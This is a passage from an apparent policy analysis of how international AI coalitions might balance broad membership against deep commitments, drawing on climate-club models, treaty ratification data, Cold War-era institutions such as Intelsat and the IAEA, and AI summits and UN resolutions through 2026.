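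In his numerical example, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 if left alone and the fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6.

| | All five join | Fifth state excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The state that proposes the treaty | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of the next three | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| The fifth state | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 2.182 | 3.465 |

When the fifth state joins, the three states in the middle cut their pollution further, because they benefit from its cuts in return. The proposer keeps a little of the gain by polluting slightly more.

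But the fifth state would be better off outside, where it could pollute as it liked and still benefit from the others' cuts. It signs only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Most real treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, can take effect without some of the relevant states. His result shows that a broad agreement can be deep, but it doesn't show that reluctant states will want to join one.

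### Risks from outsiders and free riding

The total of 30 in the disclosure example assumes that a unit of disclosure is equally useful whichever state it comes from. But for some dangers, the least careful state matters most. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) gives the example of a biological weapon designed with the help of an advanced model, which would threaten people whatever their government's alliances.

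If safety depends only on the lowest level among the five states, the three-member agreement at 7 scores 0, because two states remain outside and disclose nothing. The common rule at 2 scores 2, and so do the separate commitments, even though their total is three times that of the common rule. Including every state then matters more than getting deeper commitments from some of them, but a sixth state that stays out could bring the score back to 0.

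A state with no advanced AI developers and little computing power may add almost no risk by staying out, so it matters more which states join than how many. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals.

The total also assumes that each state does as much as it is willing to do. A government may prefer to free ride, benefiting from other countries' precautions without contributing its share. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) estimates how much free riding weakens climate policy. A country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but receives only its own share of the global benefit. In a simplified model with ten equal countries, each country acting alone would set its carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. With countries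 of realistic sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient level.

When Nordhaus modelled voluntary climate coalitions among identical countries, only those with two or three members were stable. Each new member raises the carbon price the group should charge, which increases what a country can save by leaving.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's solution was a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and make staying out expensive by putting the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 versions in a 15-region model of the world economy, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%.

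| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |

In one example from Nordhaus's model, with a $25 carbon price, joining a climate club without tariffs would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. If all the other rich countries were members and the club charged outsiders a 4% tariff, the United States would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Nordhaus also started the model from the Kyoto Protocol's original group of countries with binding targets, and without tariffs the coalition collapsed every time.

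A higher carbon price made joining the club more expensive but did not increase the tariff's cost to outsiders. At medium tariffs, the club that required a $100 carbon price produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the one that required $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. An AI coalition could make the same mistake by attaching so many conditions to membership that states choose to stay out.

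The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments change trade law to allow the tariffs. Nordhaus presented it as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal and warned of the danger to the trading system.

Denying outsiders access to chips or AI models could serve the same purpose as a climate club's tariff, but only under narrower conditions. A small climate club imposes a weak penalty because it buys only a small part of an outsider's exports. A small group of chip producers could impose a severe penalty from the start, because a few countries control the supply of the most advanced chips. Models are less suitable because outsiders can use open-weight ones instead.

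Withholding chips also costs the seller money. Nordhaus stresses that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, while most sanctions hurt both sides. Chip companies that lose customers have reason to press for exceptions, which makes the threat to withhold chips less credible. Outsiders can also retaliate, as China could by restricting rare earth exports.

Offering chips to attract members can also add to the danger that an AI coalition might want to reduce. A country that joins to get chips becomes more able to build dangerous systems if it later breaks the rules, whereas a tariff on shoes doesn't affect a country's ability to pollute. Withholding chips slows an outsider's progress even if it never joins. Chip access is more likely to influence a third state with no other supplier than to bring in China, which is building its own chips.

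### Which treaty terms attract states

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They counted ratifications up to 2006 for 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any state could ratify. They then coded each text for certain features and estimated how each feature affected ratification, controlling for the other features, the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

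| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| Technical or financial help for all members | 79% more |
| Help aimed at developing countries | 648% more |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Precise targets deterred states from joining, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Requiring unanimous decisions also had no significant effect, which is surprising because a veto should make joining less risky. Help for developing countries had by far the largest effect, multiplying ratifications by about seven and a half. The Montreal Protocol, which combines precise targets, monitoring and enforcement with such help, had 164 ratifications.

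These figures probably overstate what a drafter could achieve by adding a paragraph about aid. Governments that need developing countries in a treaty are more likely to offer them help, and Bernauer and colleagues could not fully separate this tendency from the effect of the aid itself. They also had to code enforcement as present or absent, so the provisions may have deterred nobody because they were weak. The hardest problems may be missing from the data because they never produced a treaty.

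The study also measured depth by what treaties required on paper. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, an analysis of the global trade regime, distinguishes this from depth in practice. It estimates depth in practice by how much joint membership increases trade between two countries.

Aid can offset the tendency of specific obligations to deter states from joining, which is the most useful result for AI coalitions. The Montreal Protocol's fund helps poorer countries phase out the chemicals that the treaty restricts. An AI coalition could likewise pay for testing laboratories in countries that agree to test models. Offering computing power or training with no obligation attached would probably attract members too, but it wouldn't commit them to anything.

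### Closed first, open later

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that starts closed and widens later. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that democracies should secure their AI supply chains, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. In a passage quoted in the Journal of Political Risk's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he says the coalition would next use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") while offering the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to a "wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy to promote democracy. The physicist Max Tegmark writes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, call this the "entente" strategy, and that it has been gaining support in US and allied security and technology circles.

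Amodei's later essays put more weight on controlling the technology itself. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) questioned whether existing political systems were mature enough to handle the power that AI would give them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for independent testing of the most powerful models and for governments to be able to block dangerous ones. In Ryan's summary of its international part, democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation would remain a longer-term hope.

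The 2024 plan follows the same order as Downs and colleagues' proposal and adds rewards and penalties like those of a climate club. But Downs and colleagues would admit states when they became willing to accept strict rules, while the 2024 plan requires them to support a political strategy. In the disclosure example, a non-democracy willing to accept a level of 8 might have to stay out while a democracy that would accept only 2 could join. A defender could answer that disclosures are harder to trust from a government without independent courts or a free press. That is a good reason to demand stronger inspection, but it doesn't show that the coalition should exclude a state that accepts it.

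Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objects that a closed coalition cannot inspect the places its members trust least, and that outsiders have little reason to obey rules they did not help write. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international nuclear inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that inspections are hard to negotiate among a broad group. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early, but the collapse also shows that including everyone in the talks does not guarantee an agreement.

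Another objection is that the excluded states will build their own bloc before the coalition opens. Suppose a third state values access to the coalition's chips at 10 and the burden of the conditions for joining at 6. It gains 4 by joining, so it joins if it has no alternative. But if a rival bloc offers computing power worth 7 with a burden of only 1, the state gains 6 by joining that bloc instead. If it has to choose, the first coalition must improve its offer by more than 2 to win it over. States that expect to wait years for admission also have a reason to invest in the alternative now, which makes the coalition's later offer even less attractive.

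The argument against admitting China early is that China, the leading rival, would build its own technology anyway. On this view, admission would give it chips and a say over the rules without stopping its domestic programme, while exclusion would at least slow that programme down. Democracies could then negotiate from a stronger position and offer better terms to everyone else.

This reply is more convincing about China than about third states. Most third states cannot build their own chips, so they will depend on whichever supplier accepts them first. WAICO is already admitting them, and a coalition of democracies that began admitting them later would compete with it for many of the same countries. The founders could reduce that problem by publishing the terms for later entry at the start and giving third states some of the benefits while they work toward meeting those terms.

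## What happened to earlier coalitions that spanned rival blocs or split between them?

Governments have had to choose whether to include rivals in institutions for satellites, nuclear energy, development loans, Moon missions and trade disputes. Rivals shared two of these five institutions from the start. A leading power stayed out of each of the other three and either built its own system or tried to keep its allies from joining.

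### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat, which some researchers now propose as a model for AI, ran the first global network of commercial communications satellites. It was formally open to nearly every government. Under the 1964 interim terms, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join once Intelsat's committee had approved its share of the costs.

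That share also set its votes. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that represented the United States, had 61% of the votes, against 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Newcomers could together take at most 17%, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6% (0.83 × 61%). Comsat also managed the satellites.

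This majority did not give Comsat full control. For fourteen kinds of major decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Western European members held 30.5 of the 39 points outside Comsat, so together they could block these decisions. But if the committee deadlocked for sixty days over the budgets, contracts or launches for the first satellites, Comsat needed only 8.5 more points. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly that many, so Comsat could then win with their votes, and Western Europe could delay the decision but not veto it.

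The Soviet Union declined an invitation to join Intelsat in 1964. *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified CIA memorandum, lists the Soviet objections. The Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the vote, and its officials saw Intelsat's aim of creating a single global system as hostile to their own Molniya satellites. They also objected to the requirement that Intelsat members belong to the ITU. This rule looked neutral, but it excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China, which were not ITU members.

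In April 1967 the Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik, a rival coalition to Intelsat, to eight other communist governments. The sponsors presented the plan at a UN space conference in August 1968 and invited every nation to join, with one vote each. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia embarrassed them almost immediately. Nine states signed the final agreement in November 1971, and six months later Intelsat had 83 members.

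The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik* (JAXA) gives each member one vote on the organization's board. The CIA expected Soviet officials to make the main decisions anyway, because the headquarters was in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. The CIA was assessing an adversary's project, but the Soviet Union did have a monopoly on launches. Equal votes give members little control if one of them supplies all the technology and can withhold it.

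Intelsat's members renegotiated their terms. The 1964 agreement had required a conference on permanent arrangements, and in 1971 members approved a new treaty by 73 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to The American Presidency Project's note on President Nixon's remarks. The treaty took effect in February 1973, and its terms appear in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

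| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's share of the votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| What Comsat needed to pass a major decision | Partners with another 12.5 points, or 8.5 after some deadlocks | At least three other governors, and two-thirds of the votes in all |
| Could Comsat block a major decision alone? | Yes | No, it needed three other governors |
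| Who managed the system | Comsat | A director general, after a transition |

With a two-thirds threshold, a 40% share would normally be enough to block a decision. The new treaty removed this veto by letting the board act regardless of vote shares if no more than three governors withheld their support. Intersputnik probably had little to do with these concessions. The founders had scheduled the renegotiation three years before Moscow proposed its own system, and the CIA described the outcome as a compromise among many national and regional interests.

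The new voting rules did not bring in the Soviet bloc either. Moscow preferred to use Intelsat without joining. It agreed to route part of the Washington–Moscow hotline through Intelsat satellites, while the Americans would use Soviet satellites for a parallel link. In 1985 it signed a memorandum on its rights as a user with no ownership share in Intelsat. Observers expected the Soviet Union to become a full member, but it had not done so by 1989, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation*, which reproduces a US Senate committee report from that year.

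The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* shows that China joined in 1977. Romania joined in May 1990, the Soviet Union (listed as Russia) in 1991, Czechoslovakia in 1992, Poland in 1993, Hungary in 1994, Bulgaria in 1996, Mongolia in 1997 and Cuba in 2000. East Germany became part of a member state in 1990, so every founder of Intersputnik, or its successor state, eventually belonged to Intelsat. But Romania, the first of them to join, did so seventeen years after the voting reform and only six months after the Berlin Wall fell. The end of the blocs explains this timing much better than the reform's 40% cap does, although a Comsat majority might still have deterred some of the newcomers.

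States could always belong to both Intelsat and Intersputnik. Nicaragua, an Intelsat party since the early 1970s, joined Intersputnik in the 1980s, according to *The Intersputnik System*. In 2001 Intelsat's governments privatized its satellite business and kept a small intergovernmental body to oversee the company's public obligations. Intersputnik still exists, and in 2021 it told the UN that it had a cooperation agreement with that body.

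### The Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a UN commission with the US plan for international control of nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onward, and inspect the rest. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working.

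Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, inspection would come later, and the veto would remain. The American plan would have opened Soviet industry to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Moscow was building. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

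The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, required much less of the two superpowers and had no authority over American or Soviet bombs. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The agency promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries under its safeguards do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Any UN member could join the International Atomic Energy Agency at the start by signing and ratifying its statute. Later applicants have needed a recommendation from the Board of Governors and approval from the General Conference, which includes all members. Each state on the board has one vote and none has a veto. The statute reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so both superpowers always had a place. The United States paid the largest share of the budget but got no extra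 votes.

The most important absentee was the People's Republic of China. Taiwan's government held the Chinese seat until 1971, and Beijing did not join until 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test.

Moscow had been sceptical of Eisenhower's idea, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned in 1954 that exporting reactors would spread the material for bombs. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations on the statute only after Washington made clear that it would go ahead without Moscow. Joining gave the Soviet Union a say in rules that other countries would have written without it. The United States gained an international inspection system for a technology it was about to export widely.

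At first the two superpowers cooperated very little. Soviet delegates sided with India against strict safeguards and began to support such safeguards only around 1963. By then both superpowers worried that more countries would acquire the bomb, and Moscow was particularly concerned about West Germany. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty took effect in 1970 and gave the IAEA the job of inspecting member states that had no nuclear weapons. From 1975 the superpowers also coordinated their rules on nuclear exports. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet experts gave the agency a detailed account of what had gone wrong, and within months governments had agreed on conventions for early warning and emergency help.

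The agency outlasted the Cold War and has about 180 members. Its record is good evidence that bitter rivals can run a technical inspection body together, but not that this limits the arms race between them. The world's nuclear stockpile still grew to a peak of roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all American or Soviet. The superpowers cooperated mainly on restraining other countries, which suited them both. An AI agency could develop the same way, with the United States and China agreeing more easily to inspections of other countries than of their own laboratories.

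### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to lend for roads, power lines and similar projects. Any member of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank may apply to join. A majority of the AIIB's members, holding a majority of its votes, must approve each applicant, so China alone cannot block one. Politics still affects admission, however. Taiwan belongs to the Asian Development Bank, but in 2015 the AIIB rejected its application to become a founding member.

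China subscribed about $30 billion of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's $100 billion in capital. Its share of the votes is slightly smaller, about 26%, because the rules divide some votes equally and gave each founder an extra 600. China can still block the largest decisions, such as electing the president, raising more capital and amending the charter, which require two-thirds of the members and three-quarters of the votes. The United States can similarly block amendments to the World Bank's charter, because they need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16%.

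The United States stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and urged its allies to do the same, arguing that the bank might lend on weak environmental and labour standards. The campaign failed in March 2015. Britain announced on 12 March that it would apply, and an American official complained publicly that Britain was constantly accommodating China. Germany, France and Italy followed five days later, and Australia and South Korea before the end of the month. China had set 31 March as the deadline for becoming a founding member, so after Britain's announcement any ally that waited risked losing influence over the bank's rules, and possibly contracts. The bank began with 57 founding members. Of the large rich economies, only the United States, Japan and Canada were missing, and Canada joined later.

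The powers that stayed out of the bank competed with it in some ways and worked with it in others. Japan, which leads the Asian Development Bank with the United States, announced $110 billion for infrastructure in Asia in May 2015. That December, the US Congress approved a long-delayed reform that gave China and other emerging economies more votes in the International Monetary Fund. The AIIB may have helped persuade Congress, but the timing alone does not prove it.

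The World Bank, whose largest shareholder is the United States, signed a co-financing agreement with the AIIB in April 2016. The World Bank would prepare and supervise shared projects under its own rules on procurement and on environmental and social harm. Three of the AIIB's first four loans, made in June 2016, were co-financed with other lenders. The AIIB and the World Bank each lent $216.5 million to a slum improvement programme in Indonesia. Co-financing therefore dealt with much of the American objection about standards without the United States having to join the AIIB.

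By 2025 the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank had approved 110 members, but the United States and Japan were still outside. The bank has sometimes acted against the interests of a Chinese partner. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended its activities in Russia and Belarus, although Russia is one of its largest shareholders. Concerns about Chinese control have continued, and Canada froze its dealings with the bank in June 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and accused Communist Party members of dominating it. Chinese–American relations worsened over the same decade, so the bank's broad membership did not ease the wider rivalry, though it did keep the bank itself from dividing American allies from Chinese partners.

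### The Artemis Accords and the China–Russia lunar station

The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, in October 2020. Any government may sign, including one with no space programme, as SpacePolicyOnline notes in *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026). The ten principles include transparency, emergency assistance and steps to stop one mission from interfering with another. They apply to governments' civil space activities, not to companies or national security activities.

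The signatories of the Artemis Accords have no votes on which to split. Signing does not give a country a part in Artemis, the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon, according to *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026). Countries negotiate that separately with the United States, which decides what its own missions do. The Accords have broad membership partly because signing brings few obligations and few guaranteed benefits.

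China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance, so signing would have brought China few practical benefits. Dmitry Rogozin, who headed Russia's space agency in 2020, objected that the United States had too much control over the lunar programme. In March 2021, China and Russia agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station and invited other countries to take part.

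Governments join the Accords by signing the same text, and 70 had done so by July 2026, according to *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). The station's members are harder to count because universities and companies can also sign agreements with it. By 2025 at least thirteen governments had joined: China, Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand and Venezuela. China has put the total at seventeen countries and international organisations.

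At least three states belong to both.

| State | Joined the lunar station | Signed the Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Senegal | September 2024 | July 2025 |
| Serbia | May 2024 | July 2026 |

All three joined the Chinese and Russian project first, and the United States still accepted them. They make up almost a quarter of the station's known member governments but only 4% of the Accords' signatories.

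Neither coalition has absorbed the other, and they still use the language of rivals. NASA (2026) calls the signatories "like-minded nations", although the Accords don't require them to hold particular political views. When the number of signatories reached 59 in late 2025, NASA published remarks by its acting head, Sean Duffy, contrasting their peaceful aims with those of others who "seek to weaponize the final frontier". Both programmes plan to work near the Moon's south pole, where the ice and the best-lit sites are. The Accords' promise to avoid interference would be most useful between these two programmes, but China and Russia have not accepted it. Thailand, Senegal and Serbia might pass information between the two sides, but none of them operates the missions that could interfere with each other.

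### The WTO's interim appeal arrangement

Governments that lose a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can appeal to its Appellate Body, but the body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

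In April 2020 the EU, China and seventeen other WTO members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body to use in disputes among themselves. The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) lets any WTO member join by sending a notification, and no existing participant has to approve. A participant can leave in the same way, but the text keeps its pending disputes covered, so a government cannot quit to escape a case it expects to lose. The arrangement will lapse when the Appellate Body is working again.

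Each participant may nominate one candidate for a pool of ten arbitrators. Three of the ten, selected by rotation, hear each appeal and normally decide within 90 days. The participants choose the pool by consensus, so China has no more formal say than Barbados. Consensus also lets one participant block a new arbitrator, much as the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. But the text sets no fixed term for arbitrators already in the pool, so a blocked appointment would not empty it by itself.

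The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea have stayed out of the arrangement. The United States also tried to limit the arrangement's use of WTO resources. In June 2020 its ambassador objected to creating a WTO division for the participants and to paying for it from the regular budget (Third World Network, 2020). Every WTO member has a say over that budget, so *Who's Going To Pay For Supporting The MPIA?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) concluded that a special division was not possible. An open coalition that depends on a larger organisation for staff can therefore be vulnerable to a powerful country outside the coalition.

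The United States still objects to the old system. In May 2026 it declined, for the 97th time, a proposal by 130 members to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* (2026). Earlier that year it appealed a ruling that China had won, although the appeals body had no members to hear the case, Third World Network reported. In *Would the United States Join the MPIA?*, the trade analyst Simon Lester argues that WTO dispute settlement is less effective without the United States in the arrangement.

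Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times. That total counts the EU and each of its 27 states separately, and counting the EU once leaves 35 participants. The share of trade is more informative, but it does not mean that the arrangement covers 60.4% of trade flows, because a dispute between China, which is a member, and the United States, which is not, falls outside it.

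By March 2026 the arrangement had resolved two appeals. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said its success lay less in that number than in the members' promise not to appeal rulings to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. That standard is reasonable but hard to measure, since some participants might have settled their disputes anyway.

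One of the two appeals tested whether China would accept a loss. Chinese courts had been ordering companies not to pursue cases abroad over patents that a product must use to meet a technical standard. In one case, the penalty was one million yuan for each day a company disobeyed. The EU complained, lost on its main claims before a panel, and appealed. In July 2025 the arbitrators found that the policy broke WTO rules on intellectual property, as *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict-of-Laws Rules in Intellectual Property Cases* explains.

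China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy in September 2025. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a commentary on a specialist blog, found no new orders of this kind since the ruling. But it judged compliance to be partial, because it found no withdrawal notice on the court's own websites and court materials still praised the older decisions. That is still more than the EU could have expected if China had been free to block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

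China and the EU have continued to bring disputes against each other. The EU has started a second patent case, and the two have agreed, in the WTO's *Agreed Procedures for Arbitration Under Article 25 of the DSU*, to use the arrangement for any appeal over European duties on Chinese electric cars. Participants do not always show outsiders the same restraint. In November 2025 the EU appealed a ruling in a dispute with Indonesia to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. It defended this partly by pointing out that it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to join the arrangement, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

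### Comparing the five cases

| | Was a rival inside from the start? | Did control match contribution? | Could members also join a rival body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | No | Yes, until the 40% cap of 1973 | Yes |
| IAEA | Yes, both superpowers | No, each board member had one vote | Yes, but no rival agency existed |
| AIIB | No, but many US allies were | Roughly: China has 30% of the capital and 26% of the votes | Yes, and applicants had to belong to an older bank |
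| Artemis Accords | No | There are no votes, and the United States controls its own missions | Yes |
| WTO appeal arrangement | China and the EU were, but not the United States | No, participants decide by consensus | Yes, but no rival arrangement exists |

The IAEA and the WTO arrangement both included rivals from the start, and in neither did a participant gain votes by contributing more. This is probably because a great power is unlikely to join a body in which its rival can outvote it, which fits Moscow's objection to a 0.5% vote in Intelsat. But equal votes do not guarantee a broad coalition. Intersputnik offered them, yet at first it attracted only communist states. The AIIB's experience shows that medium-sized powers may accept a founder's veto if membership offers them enough and the founder lets them keep their other ties.

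Including a rival in negotiations was not enough to secure an agreement. The Soviet Union took part in the talks on the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed because it required both sides to give up too much at once. The IAEA succeeded with a narrower task.

None of the five coalitions prohibited dual membership, so they cannot show what a prohibition would do, which is the main question raised by the American draft letter on Pax Silica. The closest evidence is Washington's campaign against the AIIB, in which it asked allies to stay out but did not threaten to expel them from another bank. The allies ignored the request. A threat to withhold advanced chips might work better, since allies risked little by joining the AIIB in 2015.

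Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of entry rules, voting and dual membership from everything else that differed between them. Several of these coalitions are well known because they lasted, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it is. Statistical studies of international organisations and war can compare many more cases. The five cases are enough to show that rivals can share an institution during a cold war and that a leading power's opposition does not always keep its allies out. They also give reason to doubt that a fairer voting rule alone will bring in a rival, because the Soviet bloc stayed out of Intelsat for seventeen years after Comsat lost its majority.

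## What have AI initiatives with members from both blocs produced?

The United States and China have attended many of the same meetings on civilian AI since 2023. Those meetings have led to several declarations and two international scientific assessments, but no binding obligations. Governments discuss military AI at separate summits and in separate resolutions. The record since then only partly supports what Kerry and colleagues argued in February 2025, that economic and security allies would achieve the deepest cooperation and that groups with a wider range of countries would find less common ground.

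### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU in November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to identify shared risks. The declaration also praises AI's benefits. Natorski (2025) found the same mix of warnings and praise in UN and OECD documents in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. This combination probably makes agreement easier, because governments that care mostly about growth can sign the same text as those that care mostly about safety.

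In a smaller session on the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of this agreement.

The full group's main product was the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China and the EU continued to back it.

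At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China sent a delegation to the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 other countries and the EU endorsed. The summit's most specific promises came from companies. Sixteen, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, with thresholds beyond which they would not develop or release a model. By March 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies published. But governments did little to check on the companies. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticises the Paris summit's programme for leaving out any follow-up from those that had made the promise.

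The Paris summit of February 2025 covered a wider subject, and its declaration had more signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the declaration, including China, France and India, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives a later count of 62, probably because it includes regional organisations such as the EU and some late additions.

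The United States refused because it wanted less international governance, and Britain refused partly because it found too little in the text. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but a government spokesperson quoted in The Standard said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security.

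The declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit commends the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it only notes the voluntary commitments made there and adds few of its own. It also lists China's 2025 World AI Conference, where Li Qiang proposed WAICO, as one of the next milestones. At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million, but countries could take part in it without signing the declaration.

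In February 2026 both powers again signed a joint declaration, the New Delhi declaration, which 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed. It calls for AI to be secure, trustworthy and robust, and refers to voluntary projects such as a shared collection of AI applications that other countries could copy. AI companies separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign without contradicting him because the declaration committed it to so little.

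Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of countries involved roughly tripled and the promises on dangerous models became vaguer. Admitting more states may have weakened the promises, but the hosts' priorities also changed. Britain had called a summit about safety, while France was trying to attract investment and India wanted to discuss development. A French summit with only twenty countries might have been just as vague about dangerous models.

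### The UN resolutions and the scientific panel

The United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI in 2024, and each backed the other's. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March with more than 120 co-sponsors, is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, is about helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The Assembly passed both without a vote. Neither created an institution or a fund, although China later set up an informal group of states at the UN to promote work on its resolution.

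In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI. Governments had committed to creating them in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must write a report that summarises existing research and is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Dialogue lasts one or two days and ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate a text there. The UN gave the process no new money from its regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026,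 *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), so it relies on existing staff and voluntary contributions.

The AI resolution passed by consensus. On the same morning, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was therefore willing to oppose a text alone, but chose not to oppose the AI resolution.

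The United States soon made its opposition public. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes American objections at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly would normally have approved without one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

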